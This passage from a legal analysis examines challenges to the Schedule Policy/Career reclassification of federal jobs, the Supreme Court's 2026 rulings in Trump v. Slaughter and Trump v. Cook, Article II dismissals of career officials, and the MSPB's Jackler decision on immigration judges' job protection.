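When OPM finished the rule in February 2026, no employees had yet lost job protections. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, Judge Cobb then let the union wait to revise its complaint until Trump signed the order naming the affected jobs. The union filed its revised complaint two weeks after the order, and the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed its own a week later.

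The Maryland case is further behind. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, gave up its own lawsuit to join it, but by mid-October Xinis had not decided whether to accept the new complaint. That complaint, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), was also written before the June order and refers to it only as "forthcoming".

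These delays let Trump reclassify the first employees before any judge had considered the merits. The plaintiffs do not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the reclassification while the cases continued. A court might have refused one, because back pay can usually make up for a wrongful dismissal later.

The June order weakened the claim that the lawsuits are premature, but the government still says the courts lack jurisdiction. The parties will probably dispute standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered a real injury. In 2025 the government argued that a group could not create an injury by spending money to respond to the policy. The Government Accountability Project now has a stronger argument for standing, because its co-plaintiff, the National Active and Retired Federal Employees Association, has members in the jobs that Trump moved.

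Seven of those members gave statements in October and asked to use pseudonyms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The government opposed the request. The employees have an obvious reason to want anonymity, since their agencies can now dismiss them without explanation.

### Whether the exemption covers career jobs

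The plaintiffs mainly argue that Congress used the phrase "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" to mean political appointees. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026) traces the wording to 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower created Schedule C for jobs of "a confidential or policy-determining character". The agency then in charge of the civil service said the schedule would separate career jobs from those that should change hands with a new administration.

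Congress expanded Eisenhower's wording in 1978. A Senate committee described the new exemption as an extension of the one for Senate-confirmed appointees, and noted that the jobs it covered were then in Schedule C or its equivalent for senior executives. The MSPB called the phrase shorthand for jobs that political appointees fill, in 1986 and again in 1997.

OPM answers that each of the four terms describes a kind of work that people other than political appointees also do. OPM's reading still fits the text better, but the 1953 order helps the plaintiffs because it shows what the words meant in personnel law before Congress adopted them. The MSPB's statements help the plaintiffs less, because the Board made them before any president had tried to apply the phrase to career staff.

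A judge probably won't defer to OPM on this question. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). CRS says it is unclear how that ruling applies when the president interprets a statute in an executive order. OPM's view would carry limited weight in any case, since the agency adopted one reading in 2024 and the opposite one in 2026.

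The Government Accountability Project also argues, more narrowly, that even if the phrase covers some career jobs, it does not cover many on Trump's list, such as that of a Navy economist who models how policies affect staffing. A judge who accepted only this argument could remove particular jobs from the schedule without striking down the whole schedule.

### Whether an exception must be "necessary"

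Section 3302 of Title 5 lets a president make "necessary exceptions" to the competitive service, as far as "conditions of good administration warrant". The Treasury employees' union said that Trump's 2025 order did not meet this requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Worker Union Sues Trump Over Ending Job Protections* (2025). The union's 2020 lawsuit had already raised the question whether judges may decide what is necessary or must accept the president's judgment.

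The best precedent for the union is one of its own cases, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Horner* (1988). OPM had moved a group of competitive-service jobs into Schedule B, saying new examinations for them would cost too much. The federal appeals court in Washington found the decision arbitrary because OPM had not supported that claim. As CRS explains, the court also concluded that section 3302 and related provisions require judges to review such decisions meaningfully, and that OPM may make an exception only when good administration makes it necessary.

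OPM calls *Horner* "clearly inapposite" because this time it has explained its decision at length. Its 2026 rule defends the schedule as a whole at length but doesn't explain why each job had to leave the competitive service. In his June order, Trump declares in one sentence that all the exceptions are "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration". The only facts in the order are the survey figures on how hard supervisors find it to dismiss people.

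Trump's changes to the schedule may have made it harder to show that the exception is necessary. In *Horner*, OPM wanted to avoid the cost of competitive examinations. Agencies must still fill Schedule Policy/Career jobs on the competitive model, so the exception mainly makes dismissal easier. The plaintiffs can ask why agencies need an exception from hiring rules they will still largely follow. The government can reply that good administration includes removing people as well as hiring them, and that section 7511 expressly links some presidential exceptions to the loss of appeal rights.

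### Why it matters that the president chose the jobs

In *Horner*, the court reviewed a decision by OPM. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's final decision if it is unlawful, arbitrary or poorly reasoned, and it generally requires agencies to seek public comment before they make rules. Courts have held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Trump took over from OPM the choice of which jobs to reclassify in 2025, which may have put the list itself beyond the kind of review that OPM failed in *Horner*.

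The plaintiffs can still challenge OPM's rule under the Act, which CRS expects to cover final decisions by agencies that carry out a president's order. The Government Accountability Project argues that OPM dismissed better training for managers as an alternative without showing that it had tried such training. The group also objects that OPM drew heavily on Sherk's *Tales From the Swamp* without acknowledging that he was back at the White House and had helped design the schedule.

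Trump's orders did not make every change by themselves, because OPM needed the rule to repeal the 2024 provision that let employees keep their rights after an involuntary move. OPM nonetheless describes the orders as "self-executing", which would mean that the rule merely brought the regulations into line with them. If that were right, a successful lawsuit against the rule would achieve little.

The plaintiffs challenge the orders directly by arguing that Trump acted "ultra vires", meaning that he exceeded the powers Congress gave him. A judge hearing this claim would consider whether the law permits the schedule, much more than how good the president's reasons were. In the Maryland case, the government said that such a claim requires "an unambiguous lack of authority". That standard would be difficult to meet, because two administrations have read the same phrase in the law in opposite ways,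 each with some basis.

The plaintiffs also argue that the president's constitutional powers do not allow him to override Congress's rules for the civil service. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim of presidential power in October, in a case about dismissals outside the new schedule.

### Whether earned job protection is property

The due process argument builds on *Loudermill*, in which the Supreme Court treated a protected job as property. The Government Accountability Project says employees have a property interest in both their jobs and the protections themselves. On this view, the government had to give employees notice and a hearing before reclassifying them, even if their agencies never dismiss them.

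Under OPM's rule, employees will not receive individual due process when their jobs are reclassified. The reasoning dates to Rigas's 2020 instructions, which treated reclassification as a policy for a whole class of jobs. Congress could likewise repeal the protections for all federal employees without hearing from each of them.

But Trump applied an existing exemption to particular job descriptions rather than changing the rules for everyone. If the published counts are right, each description covers fewer than two employees on average, and many probably cover only one. A decision about one person's duties looks more like an individual finding than a general policy.

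A hearing could also correct mistakes. According to the complaint, some reclassified employees say their official job descriptions do not match their work. If the NOAA policy analyst's description listed drafting policy when she actually compiled data, a hearing would let her show the error before she lost her protection.

OPM seems to have recognised that consent might matter. The first version of its form for reclassified employees included a statement that they "knowingly and voluntarily" accepted the reassignment, and a warning that they could lose their jobs if they did not agree. OPM soon replaced that wording. A signed form might have helped the government argue that employees had given up their rights, though a court could well have doubted that they agreed voluntarily when threatened with dismissal.

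The due process claim is vulnerable because it depends partly on the dispute over the statute. If Trump has classified a job correctly, its holder may have no property interest left to defend. The claim is stronger for people who had earned protection before the reclassification than for people hired afterwards.

### Whether a short first list helps the government

Under the major questions doctrine, judges look for clear permission from Congress before they let the executive use an old law to claim a new power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over electricity generation. The Government Accountability Project bases its complaint on the wording and history of the 1978 Act, but some of its facts would also support a major questions argument. No president had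 put career staff under the exemption in more than four decades, and OPM expected to move about 50,000 jobs.

The short June list makes the change look less dramatic. The government could also argue that the doctrine mostly applies to rules for the public and the economy, while this dispute is about how the president manages his own staff under a law that expressly gives him a role.

However, the size of the first list does not limit the power the government claims. In its final rule, OPM still called 50,000 jobs a reasonable estimate. A judge who looked only at the first list would ignore how many more jobs the same reading would let the president move. The short list weakens the argument somewhat, as do the doctrine's uncertain application to personnel decisions and the president's express powers over the civil service. The plaintiffs have a better chance arguing about what the phrase itself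 means.

### What each ruling would mean for employees already moved

If the courts dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction, the NOAA analyst would remain an at-will employee without knowing whether the schedule was lawful. That question might have to wait until an agency fired someone who could sue. A ruling that the statute allows the schedule would also leave her an at-will employee, and it would remove a major obstacle to adding more positions to the list.

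She would gain most from a ruling that the exemption covers only political appointees. NOAA would again need cause to dismiss her, and her successor would have the same protection. But an injunction might at first cover only members of the groups that sued, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) not to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A colleague who belonged to none of those groups might have to bring her own case.

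A judge might instead set aside OPM's rule because its reasoning was inadequate. The 2024 provision that lets employees keep the rights they have earned would then probably return, since Trump's orders had not suspended it. The analyst could recover her rights to notice and appeal, but someone hired to replace her could not claim them. The MSPB would also have to restore a related right of appeal that it deleted from its own regulations in February 2026. OPM could then reissue the rule with a better explanation.

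A win on due process might not last. NOAA might have to give the analyst notice and let her argue that her job does not influence policy, but if she lost that argument, the government could reclassify her again. If a court ruled against the order on necessity, Trump could sign a new one with fuller reasons. A ruling that some jobs do not fit the exemption would help only the people in those jobs, and other reclassified employees would remain at will.

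The losing side would almost certainly appeal, and the Maryland case would go to a different appeals court from the others, so the two courts could disagree. If NOAA dismissed the analyst in the meantime, a later victory for the plaintiffs would not automatically give her the job back. She would probably have to appeal to the MSPB, normally within 30 days, so she might need to file an appeal she expected to lose to preserve her claim.

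## Trump v. Slaughter and the dismissal of staff under the Constitution

The lawsuits over Schedule Policy/Career are mainly about what Congress meant in 1978. In other cases the administration claims more broadly that the Constitution lets it dismiss many career officials regardless of what Congress has enacted. If that is correct, the government did not need the new schedule for those officials, because it could already have dismissed them without cause.

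The claim rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. It became more plausible on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect the leaders of most agencies from dismissal. The majority did not say whether its reasoning also applies to staff.

### The dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws on competition and consumer protection. Five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms, lead it, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 law that created the commission allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

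In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of those failings. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited Article II. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued to get her job back. A district judge ruled for her because the Supreme Court had upheld the same law 90 years earlier.

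That precedent was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by filling in the details of its laws and helped the courts by judging cases, and so used no part of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection for their leaders.

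### The majority and the dissent

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the 1787 decision to have a single president. Most states then had weak governors who could not act without a council's consent, and the framers wanted one person whom the public could hold responsible. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so other officials must use executive power on his behalf. If he could not dismiss them, Roberts argued, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters would not know whom to blame.

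The Constitution does not say whether the president may dismiss these officials, so Roberts relied heavily on a debate in the First Congress. In 1789, while creating the first government departments, the House of Representatives deleted a clause that made the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president, because the clause might have suggested that Congress was granting a power he already had. Roberts concluded that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress therefore cannot limit it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, replied that the House had decided only that a president may dismiss officials when Congress has set no limits.

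Roberts then turned to the FTC's current work, all of which he considered executive power. The agency writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for large sums, including $2.5 billion from Amazon in 2025. The justices could have left the 1935 ruling in place for weaker agencies. But Roberts accepted only its point that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president, and added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

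Supporters of independent agencies often say that these agencies put expertise above politics. Roberts answered that an agency protected from the president tends to become more responsive to Congress. He also rejected Slaughter's proposal that courts uphold any reasonable limit on dismissals, because Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had not done so in the 90 years that the 1935 ruling had stood.

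Her strongest argument was that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling. Within weeks of it, the House amended a bill to give members of the new National Labor Relations Board the same protection from dismissal. Congress also required many boards to include both parties, but a president who can dismiss members at will can remove those from the other party. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled in Slaughter.

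Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this concern. He wrote separately that Congress might never have let agencies write so many rules and judge so many disputes if it had known that presidents would control the agencies. He wanted courts to limit those powers, while Sotomayor would have kept the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

### Why Federal Reserve governors kept their protection

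On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in a case about the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump said he was dismissing one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office.

The justices held, by five votes to four, that the governors' protection is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a dismissal takes effect (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter* (Lucas, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*, 2026). Cook could therefore stay in office while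 her lawsuit continued. A governor accused of misconduct now has a right to answer the charge, which is much of what the NOAA policy analyst lost when Trump reclassified her job.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the exception rests on a historical tradition of regulating monetary policy independently. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in the republic's early decades, influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. In *Cook*, Roberts wrote that the founders knew the harm that even a suspicion of political manipulation could do.

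Sotomayor agreed with that history but asked why it should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy, when political interference also harms other public functions. She noted that the Federal Reserve has gained powers, including the power to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter’s Silence*, thinks the exception has weak historical support but makes sense in practice.

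The exception offers little protection to other agencies. If Congress created an agency today to oversee a new technology, that agency could not cite a predecessor from the 1790s, no matter how much damage political interference in its work might do.

### What the ruling could mean for staff

Slaughter was a principal officer, while career staff are inferior officers or employees. Roberts wrote that the Court was not deciding "the fate of officials not before us", so the ruling does not directly remove job protection from anyone below the top level. The dispute is over whether its reasoning also applies to career staff.

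#### The argument that staff may lose protection

Roberts rarely used the three classes. He wrote instead about the president's "subordinates" and concluded: "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." Many people who don't lead agencies fit that description. Bednar gives the examples of a border agent who seizes drugs and a Social Security clerk who turns down a disability claim, both of whom carry out federal law.

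The opinion also lacks a reassurance that the Court has often given. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), Roberts struck down protection for members of a board that oversees auditors, but he added that nothing in the opinion should cast doubt on the civil service system within independent agencies. Roberts probably did not forget this reassurance in *Slaughter*, because Sotomayor complained about its absence in her dissent. The government had also acknowledged at oral argument that its logic extended to inferior officers and might reach career civil servants.

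Bednar suggests that Roberts may have chosen the word "subordinates" because he wanted to hold his majority together, thought readers would take it to mean principal officers, or meant to change the law for staff.

Government lawyers rely even more on a phrase from *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). The Court ruled there that Congress could not protect the sole director of a financial regulator from dismissal. Roberts described an existing exception for "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". The administration reads these words as a limit, so Congress may protect a minor official but not a senior manager. If courts accept this reading, which OPM shares, many senior staff could lose their protection without being reclassified.

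#### The argument that Congress may still protect them

The main precedent for staff is *United States v. Perkins* (1886). The Navy had dismissed a cadet-engineer to save money, although the law allowed his removal only if he failed an examination or a court-martial found misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that when Congress lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. The *Seila Law* phrase does not appear in *Perkins*, and the Court's rule did not depend on how minor the engineer's duties were.

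The majority in *Slaughter* did not cite *Perkins*, but it relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which had accepted *Perkins*. *Myers* concerned a postmaster whom President Woodrow Wilson dismissed without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft ruled for the government, but he recognised that Congress may restrict department heads' power to remove officers when it lets them appoint those officers. The two cases are consistent because the president had appointed the postmaster with the Senate's approval, while the Navy engineer in *Perkins* came under the rule for officers whom department heads appoint. Most career officials resemble the engineer in this respect.

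Gorsuch's separate opinion also favours a narrow reading. He described the Court as holding that presidents must be able to remove "principal officers", and wrote that civil service law ordinarily gives rank-and-file staff considerable protection. He then cited OPM's Schedule Policy/Career rule as a way for presidents to increase their control over staff. Presidents would hardly need such a rule if the Constitution already let them dismiss anyone. However, Gorsuch was writing only for himself. He also quoted James Madison's view that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers to the president, and the government can use that quotation to support its case.

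Another argument is that the president already has the control he needs over inferior officers through their supervisors. By definition, an inferior officer works under a principal officer who can overrule her, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss nearly every principal officer. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) argue in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that inferior officers therefore never use executive power independently. Even Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading supporter of presidential control, accepted that Congress could protect inferior officers because they are subordinate to someone the president can remove.

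This answers the worry that a protected official might make a final decision the president opposes. It is less convincing about delay, because a superior cannot overrule a draft she never receives. Still, civil service law allows agencies to dismiss people for failing to do their work. The government would have to show that having to prove such a failure prevents the president from doing his job, which is much harder to argue than what it argued successfully in *Slaughter*.

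The ruling may have removed one objection to protecting staff, which is that two layers of protection separate them from the president. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, Congress had protected the board's members from dismissal by commissioners who were themselves protected. The president can now dismiss most commissioners at will, so the staff beneath them have at most one layer of protection between themselves and someone who answers to him.

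Precedent therefore favours the staff, although some of the majority's broad language favours the government. The age of *Perkins* alone offers little reassurance, since the Court has just overruled a unanimous 91-year-old decision. But to reach the same result for staff, the justices would have to reject a principle that several of the authorities they cited in *Slaughter* accept.

### The dismissal of FEMA's finance chief

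A federal judge in Virginia soon had to apply *Slaughter* to a career official. Mary Comans was chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) until the administration dismissed her in February 2025. She supervised about 450 people and managed a budget of roughly $45 billion. She belonged to the Senior Executive Service, whose career members have their own protection against dismissal under the 1978 Act.

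The government argued that Article II overrode this protection because Comans was an inferior officer with policy-making or administrative authority. After *Slaughter*, it added that the ruling's principles were not limited to principal officers.

Comans's job shows how hard it can be to tell an officer from an employee. Baker and colleagues explain that most of her work did not involve the "significant authority" that makes someone an officer. She ran financial systems and advised her superiors, but she made no rules, judged no disputes and brought no lawsuits. She did not decide who was eligible for grants or have the final say over FEMA's budget request.

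FEMA's regulations did assign some decisions to her, though her superiors could overrule her. She could approve interim funding for the costs of managing disaster aid, change the limit on a grant recipient's administrative costs, and extend the time for setting that limit. Baker and colleagues conclude that this authority probably made her an inferior officer, but they call the question close.

Judge Michael Nachmanoff doubted that she was one, but in July 2026 he found that he did not have to decide, because under *Perkins* Congress could protect her either way. He asked whether the limits on removing her prevented the president from carrying out his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no'". In his view, *Slaughter* had left the line of cases beginning with *Perkins* intact.

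The ruling is good evidence that judges can accept *Slaughter* and still protect senior staff. The government lost even though it had a stronger case with Comans than it would with most career officials, few of whom manage so much money. But Nachmanoff is a district judge, so other courts need not follow his ruling.

If a higher court overruled *Perkins*, the details of Comans's duties would become important. Two officials with the same title and pay could have different rights because a regulation gave only one of them a decision to make. The number of people they supervised or the size of their budgets would not be enough to determine their rights.

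### Other dismissals that cite Article II

The administration has tried to avoid the ordinary dismissal procedure with letters that cite the Constitution instead of a cause. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, received one in July 2025. According to NOTUS, it cited Article II and "the laws of the United States". She argues that she was really dismissed because of her perceived politics or because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of Trump.

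In *Comey v. DOJ* (2026), the government asked Judge Jesse Furman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss Comey's lawsuit because federal employees must normally go to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) first. He refused in April 2026. As SDNY Blog explains, the law sends employees to the Board when an agency has fired them for a cause that promotes the efficiency of the service, but the government claimed no such cause. Because it relied on the Constitution alone, it could not insist on the usual procedure.

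Nachmanoff let Comans sue for much the same reason. She had gone to the MSPB first, where the government argued that the Board had no power to hear a dismissal under Article II. When she went to court, the government argued that her case belonged before the Board. If both arguments had succeeded, neither the Board nor the court would have heard her case.

The government may be able to close this route to court easily. An agency that cited an ordinary cause as well as Article II could argue that the employee had to go to the MSPB first.

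In October, Furman rejected the constitutional claim itself. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", Wagner reported. George Chuzi, a lawyer for dismissed federal employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026) that the Comey and Comans rulings matter to other career staff who received similar letters. The rulings help those employees, although each may still have to sue.

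#### The immigration judge dismissed on the bench

A ruling of December 1, 2026 concerned Tania Nemer, an official with less protection to begin with. She was an immigration judge, a Justice Department official who decides deportation and similar cases. In February 2025, while she was still in a two-year probationary period, officials interrupted a hearing she was conducting and told her she was dismissed. She says the department dismissed her because of her sex, national origin and political affiliation.

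According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting her, the government replied that because she was an officer, neither the First Amendment nor Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, applied to her removal. On that view, a president could dismiss all recently hired female immigration judges because of their sex. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected this argument, holding that Article II gives the executive no "free rein" to violate Title VII or the First Amendment when it dismisses immigration judges, as Naham (2026) reported in *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*.

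The ruling lets Nemer seek evidence from the government, but she must still prove why it dismissed her. It also does little to settle whether Congress may require cause for dismissal, because her claims concern only forbidden motives.

For people in Schedule Policy/Career, though, the motive for a dismissal matters most, because their agencies can already dismiss them without cause. If the government had won its argument against Nemer, those who count as officers might also have lost any constitutional claim that their agency dismissed them for their politics.

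#### The case before the full appeals court

Wagner (2026) notes in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that other former immigration judges are challenging their dismissals. In *Jackler*, the most important pending case, the MSPB ruled that two of them were inferior officers whom the president could remove at will. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to review that decision, as Law360 reported in *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. Appeals courts normally use panels of three judges and reserve full hearings for exceptional cases.

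The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its decision will matter more than those of Nachmanoff, Furman and Sooknanan because the MSPB must follow it. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, calls the case perhaps the most important for federal employees since 1883. She was writing for Justice Connection, which has filed briefs supporting the dismissed judges.

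In *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026) argue that the civil service reforms of the late nineteenth century built on practices from the founding era, and that all three branches of government accepted them. The emphasis on the founding is shrewd because, in *Slaughter*, Roberts gave little weight to a century of independent commissions but treated the practice of the first Congresses as close to decisive.

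### Which protections Congress can still create

| Official | May Congress require a cause for dismissal? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Head or board member of an agency that uses executive power | No | *Slaughter* |
| Federal Reserve governor | Yes | *Cook* |
| Judge of a specialised body such as the Tax Court | Undecided | The Court left the question open in *Slaughter* |
| Inferior officer whom a department head appoints | Yes for now, but the government disputes it | *Perkins*, *Comans* |
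| Employee without significant authority | Yes, with the least doubt | *Perkins* and the cases that follow it |

Congress can be most confident about protecting employees such as the analyst, who advises and drafts but makes no binding decisions. Even if the Supreme Court adopted the narrow phrase from *Seila Law* as a rule, it would be hard to describe her as having policy-making authority of her own. None of the rulings above supports OPM's doubts about protecting employees who shape policy.

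Protection for inferior officers is less secure. It is the law today, and the judges in Virginia and New York have upheld it since *Slaughter*. But Congress could not safely assume, when designing a new agency, that the agency's senior career officials would keep their protection for decades, especially those who can issue rules, grant licences or order companies to act.

Congress's constitutional power to protect employees helps them only if Congress uses it clearly. The analyst lost her protection through the exemption that the 1978 Act left undefined, not through *Slaughter*.

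Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by limiting experts to testing and advising and leaving every binding decision to the agency head. The experts would then probably count as employees, and the agency would need cause to dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. But the agency head could ignore the finding, and the president could dismiss a head who accepted it.

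## The Merit Systems Protection Board after its members lost their protection

Most career staff rely on the Merit Systems Protection Board to reverse dismissals made without cause. Until 2025, the Board's members were also protected from dismissal. Since they lost that protection, the Board has ruled that it cannot hear appeals from some of the officials it used to protect, and OPM has taken over several kinds of appeal.

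### Why the members had fixed terms

Before 1978 the Civil Service Commission both managed the federal workforce and judged employees' appeals, so people who objected to its policies had to complain to the body that made them. Congressional investigators had also found that Richard Nixon's White House got around the merit rules to place supporters in career jobs. Congress responded by giving appeals to a separate three-member board, with no more than two members from the same party.

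The board's three members serve staggered seven-year terms, so a president would not normally choose all of them in four years. A president cannot reappoint someone who has served a full term, which gives members one less reason to please him. The 1978 Act also let the president dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same limit that once protected FTC commissioners.

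### The removal of Cathy Harris

On February 10, 2025, Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member whose term ran until 2028, without citing a cause. A district judge reinstated her eight days later. On March 5 she ordered the Agriculture Department to take back nearly 6,000 probationary employees for 45 days while the Office of Special Counsel examined their dismissals. A member whom the president could fire for displeasing him might have hesitated to sign that order.

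The other Democratic member left at about the same time, when his term ended. On April 9 Chief Justice Roberts let the government remove Harris again while her case continued, which left Henry Kerner, a Republican, as the only member. The Board needs two members to decide a case. Its administrative judges kept holding hearings and making first decisions, but when either side asked the full Board to review a decision, the case had to wait. The Board regained its quorum in October 2025, after the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee James Woodruff. The legal database Counsel Stack lists no published opinions from the Board between March 14 and November 25 that year.

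The Board also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, even though its members were then protected from dismissal, because its seats stayed empty under two presidents.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Harris on December 5, 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Presidential Removal of MSPB and NLRB Members*, the majority found that the Board had substantial executive power, so Congress could not protect its members from removal. Harris had asked the court to strike down the powers that conflicted with this protection and leave the protection in place. The court refused, but did not decide whether Congress may protect members of a body that only judges cases.

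The Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's appeal on June 30, 2026, the day after it decided *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. By then the administration had also moved the Board's attorney-advisers, who draft its decisions, into Schedule Policy/Career, Baker and colleagues report. The lawyers who draft rulings against agencies are therefore now at-will employees themselves. Baker and colleagues add that the Board has stopped describing itself to the public as "independent".

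### The Jackler and Jaroch decision

Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges with permanent appointments. The Justice Department dismissed both on February 14, 2025, without giving a reason. Ricketts (2026) writes in *Quick Take*, an article for Justice Connection, that the evidence shows the department had mistaken them for probationary employees.

That August, one of the Board's administrative judges ordered the department to reinstate them, because the department admitted that it had not followed the ordinary procedure. The department argued that Article II let it dismiss them anyway. The judge declined to consider this argument, since the Board had long held that it could not strike down a statute.

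Kerner and Woodruff reversed that decision on March 20, 2026. In the MSPB's *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026), they wrote that they were not striking down the law on dismissals, only deciding whether it could apply to these two people. They adopted a test with two questions:

1. Is the official an inferior officer, rather than an employee?
2. If so, does the officer have only limited duties, with no policy-making or administrative authority?

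An inferior officer keeps the statutory protection only if the answer to the second question is yes. The president or a department head can dismiss any other inferior officer at will, and the Board must reject the appeal without reviewing any aspect of the dismissal.

The members found that immigration judges are inferior officers because they hold continuing posts, take evidence, issue subpoenas and decide whether people may stay in the country. They also concluded that the judges had too much authority for Congress to protect their jobs. They stressed that the judges use independent judgement, that their decisions become final if nobody appeals, and that immigration policy affects the country's foreign relations.

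The members decided that the Board could not review the dismissals at all, which went further than the Justice Department had asked. The department had told them that they had the power to hear the appeals, and the dismissed judges agreed. The members were still entitled to check this, because tribunals must confirm their own jurisdiction.

The case also raised the question of whether the Justice Department's legal opinions bind the Board. In September 2025 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had published an opinion that the Board could consider this kind of constitutional argument. The department said the opinion was binding. Kerner and Woodruff avoided the question by relying on the Board's earlier cases. If such opinions bind the Board, its members must follow the administration's lawyers on any legal question those lawyers choose to answer.

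On May 11 the Board applied the ruling to another group of immigration judges in *11 Terminated DOJ Immigration Judges Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026). These judges argued, among other things, that the department had carried out a layoff without following the layoff rules. The administrative judge had dismissed their appeals for not meeting the conditions to appeal. The Board replaced that reason with the constitutional one and refused to consider the layoff claims.

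### Who would lose protection under the test

Bednar and a fellow law professor, Amy Wildermuth, have been the ruling's most detailed critics. They and a co-author agree that immigration judges are inferior officers but reject the second half of the test (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*). They warn that it could end protection for career senior executives, government lawyers who decide whom to charge, and Food and Drug Administration reviewers who approve products. It would also end protection for nearly everyone who judges cases inside an agency, although Congress protected many of these officials so that they could rule against the government.

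Their best argument is that the test is nearly circular. People become officers by exercising significant authority, and then lose their protection because that authority is significant. Some officers can still be protected. The Board's own example is the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a prosecutor with a limited assignment, but few career officials have a job like that.

The professors also dispute the weight the Board gave to decisions that become final when nobody appeals. *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026), filed with the appeals court in July, cites *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a superior must be able to review the decisions of judges who decide patent disputes but need not review every one. They argue that the same reasoning should apply to immigration judges, because the attorney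 general can review any of their decisions.

They find no support in earlier cases for asking how important an official's policy area is. An area's importance can also change while the official's job stays the same. Census methods seemed purely technical until the 1990s, when members of Congress realised that the methods would affect how electoral districts were drawn.

Bednar and Wildermuth probably overstate the ruling's reach. They argue that it could remove protection from most federal employees, including many of the 44,525 Internal Revenue Service staff who examine returns, collect taxes and investigate, and even park staff who write speeding tickets. Senior officials do not normally review these employees' decisions. But the test applies only to inferior officers, and the Board wrote that the government's argument did not extend to the many protected employees who are not officers.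 A park ranger would lose her protection only if writing tickets made her an officer. That seems unlikely, though no court has drawn a precise line between officers and employees. Unless a court does so, the Board will draw it case by case.

Their warning about layoffs is better founded. They argue that an agency could avoid the layoff rules, which favour veterans and longer-serving staff, by dismissing officers one at a time under Article II. The Board's refusal in May to hear the 11 judges' layoff claims shows how this could happen.

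### The appeal to the Federal Circuit

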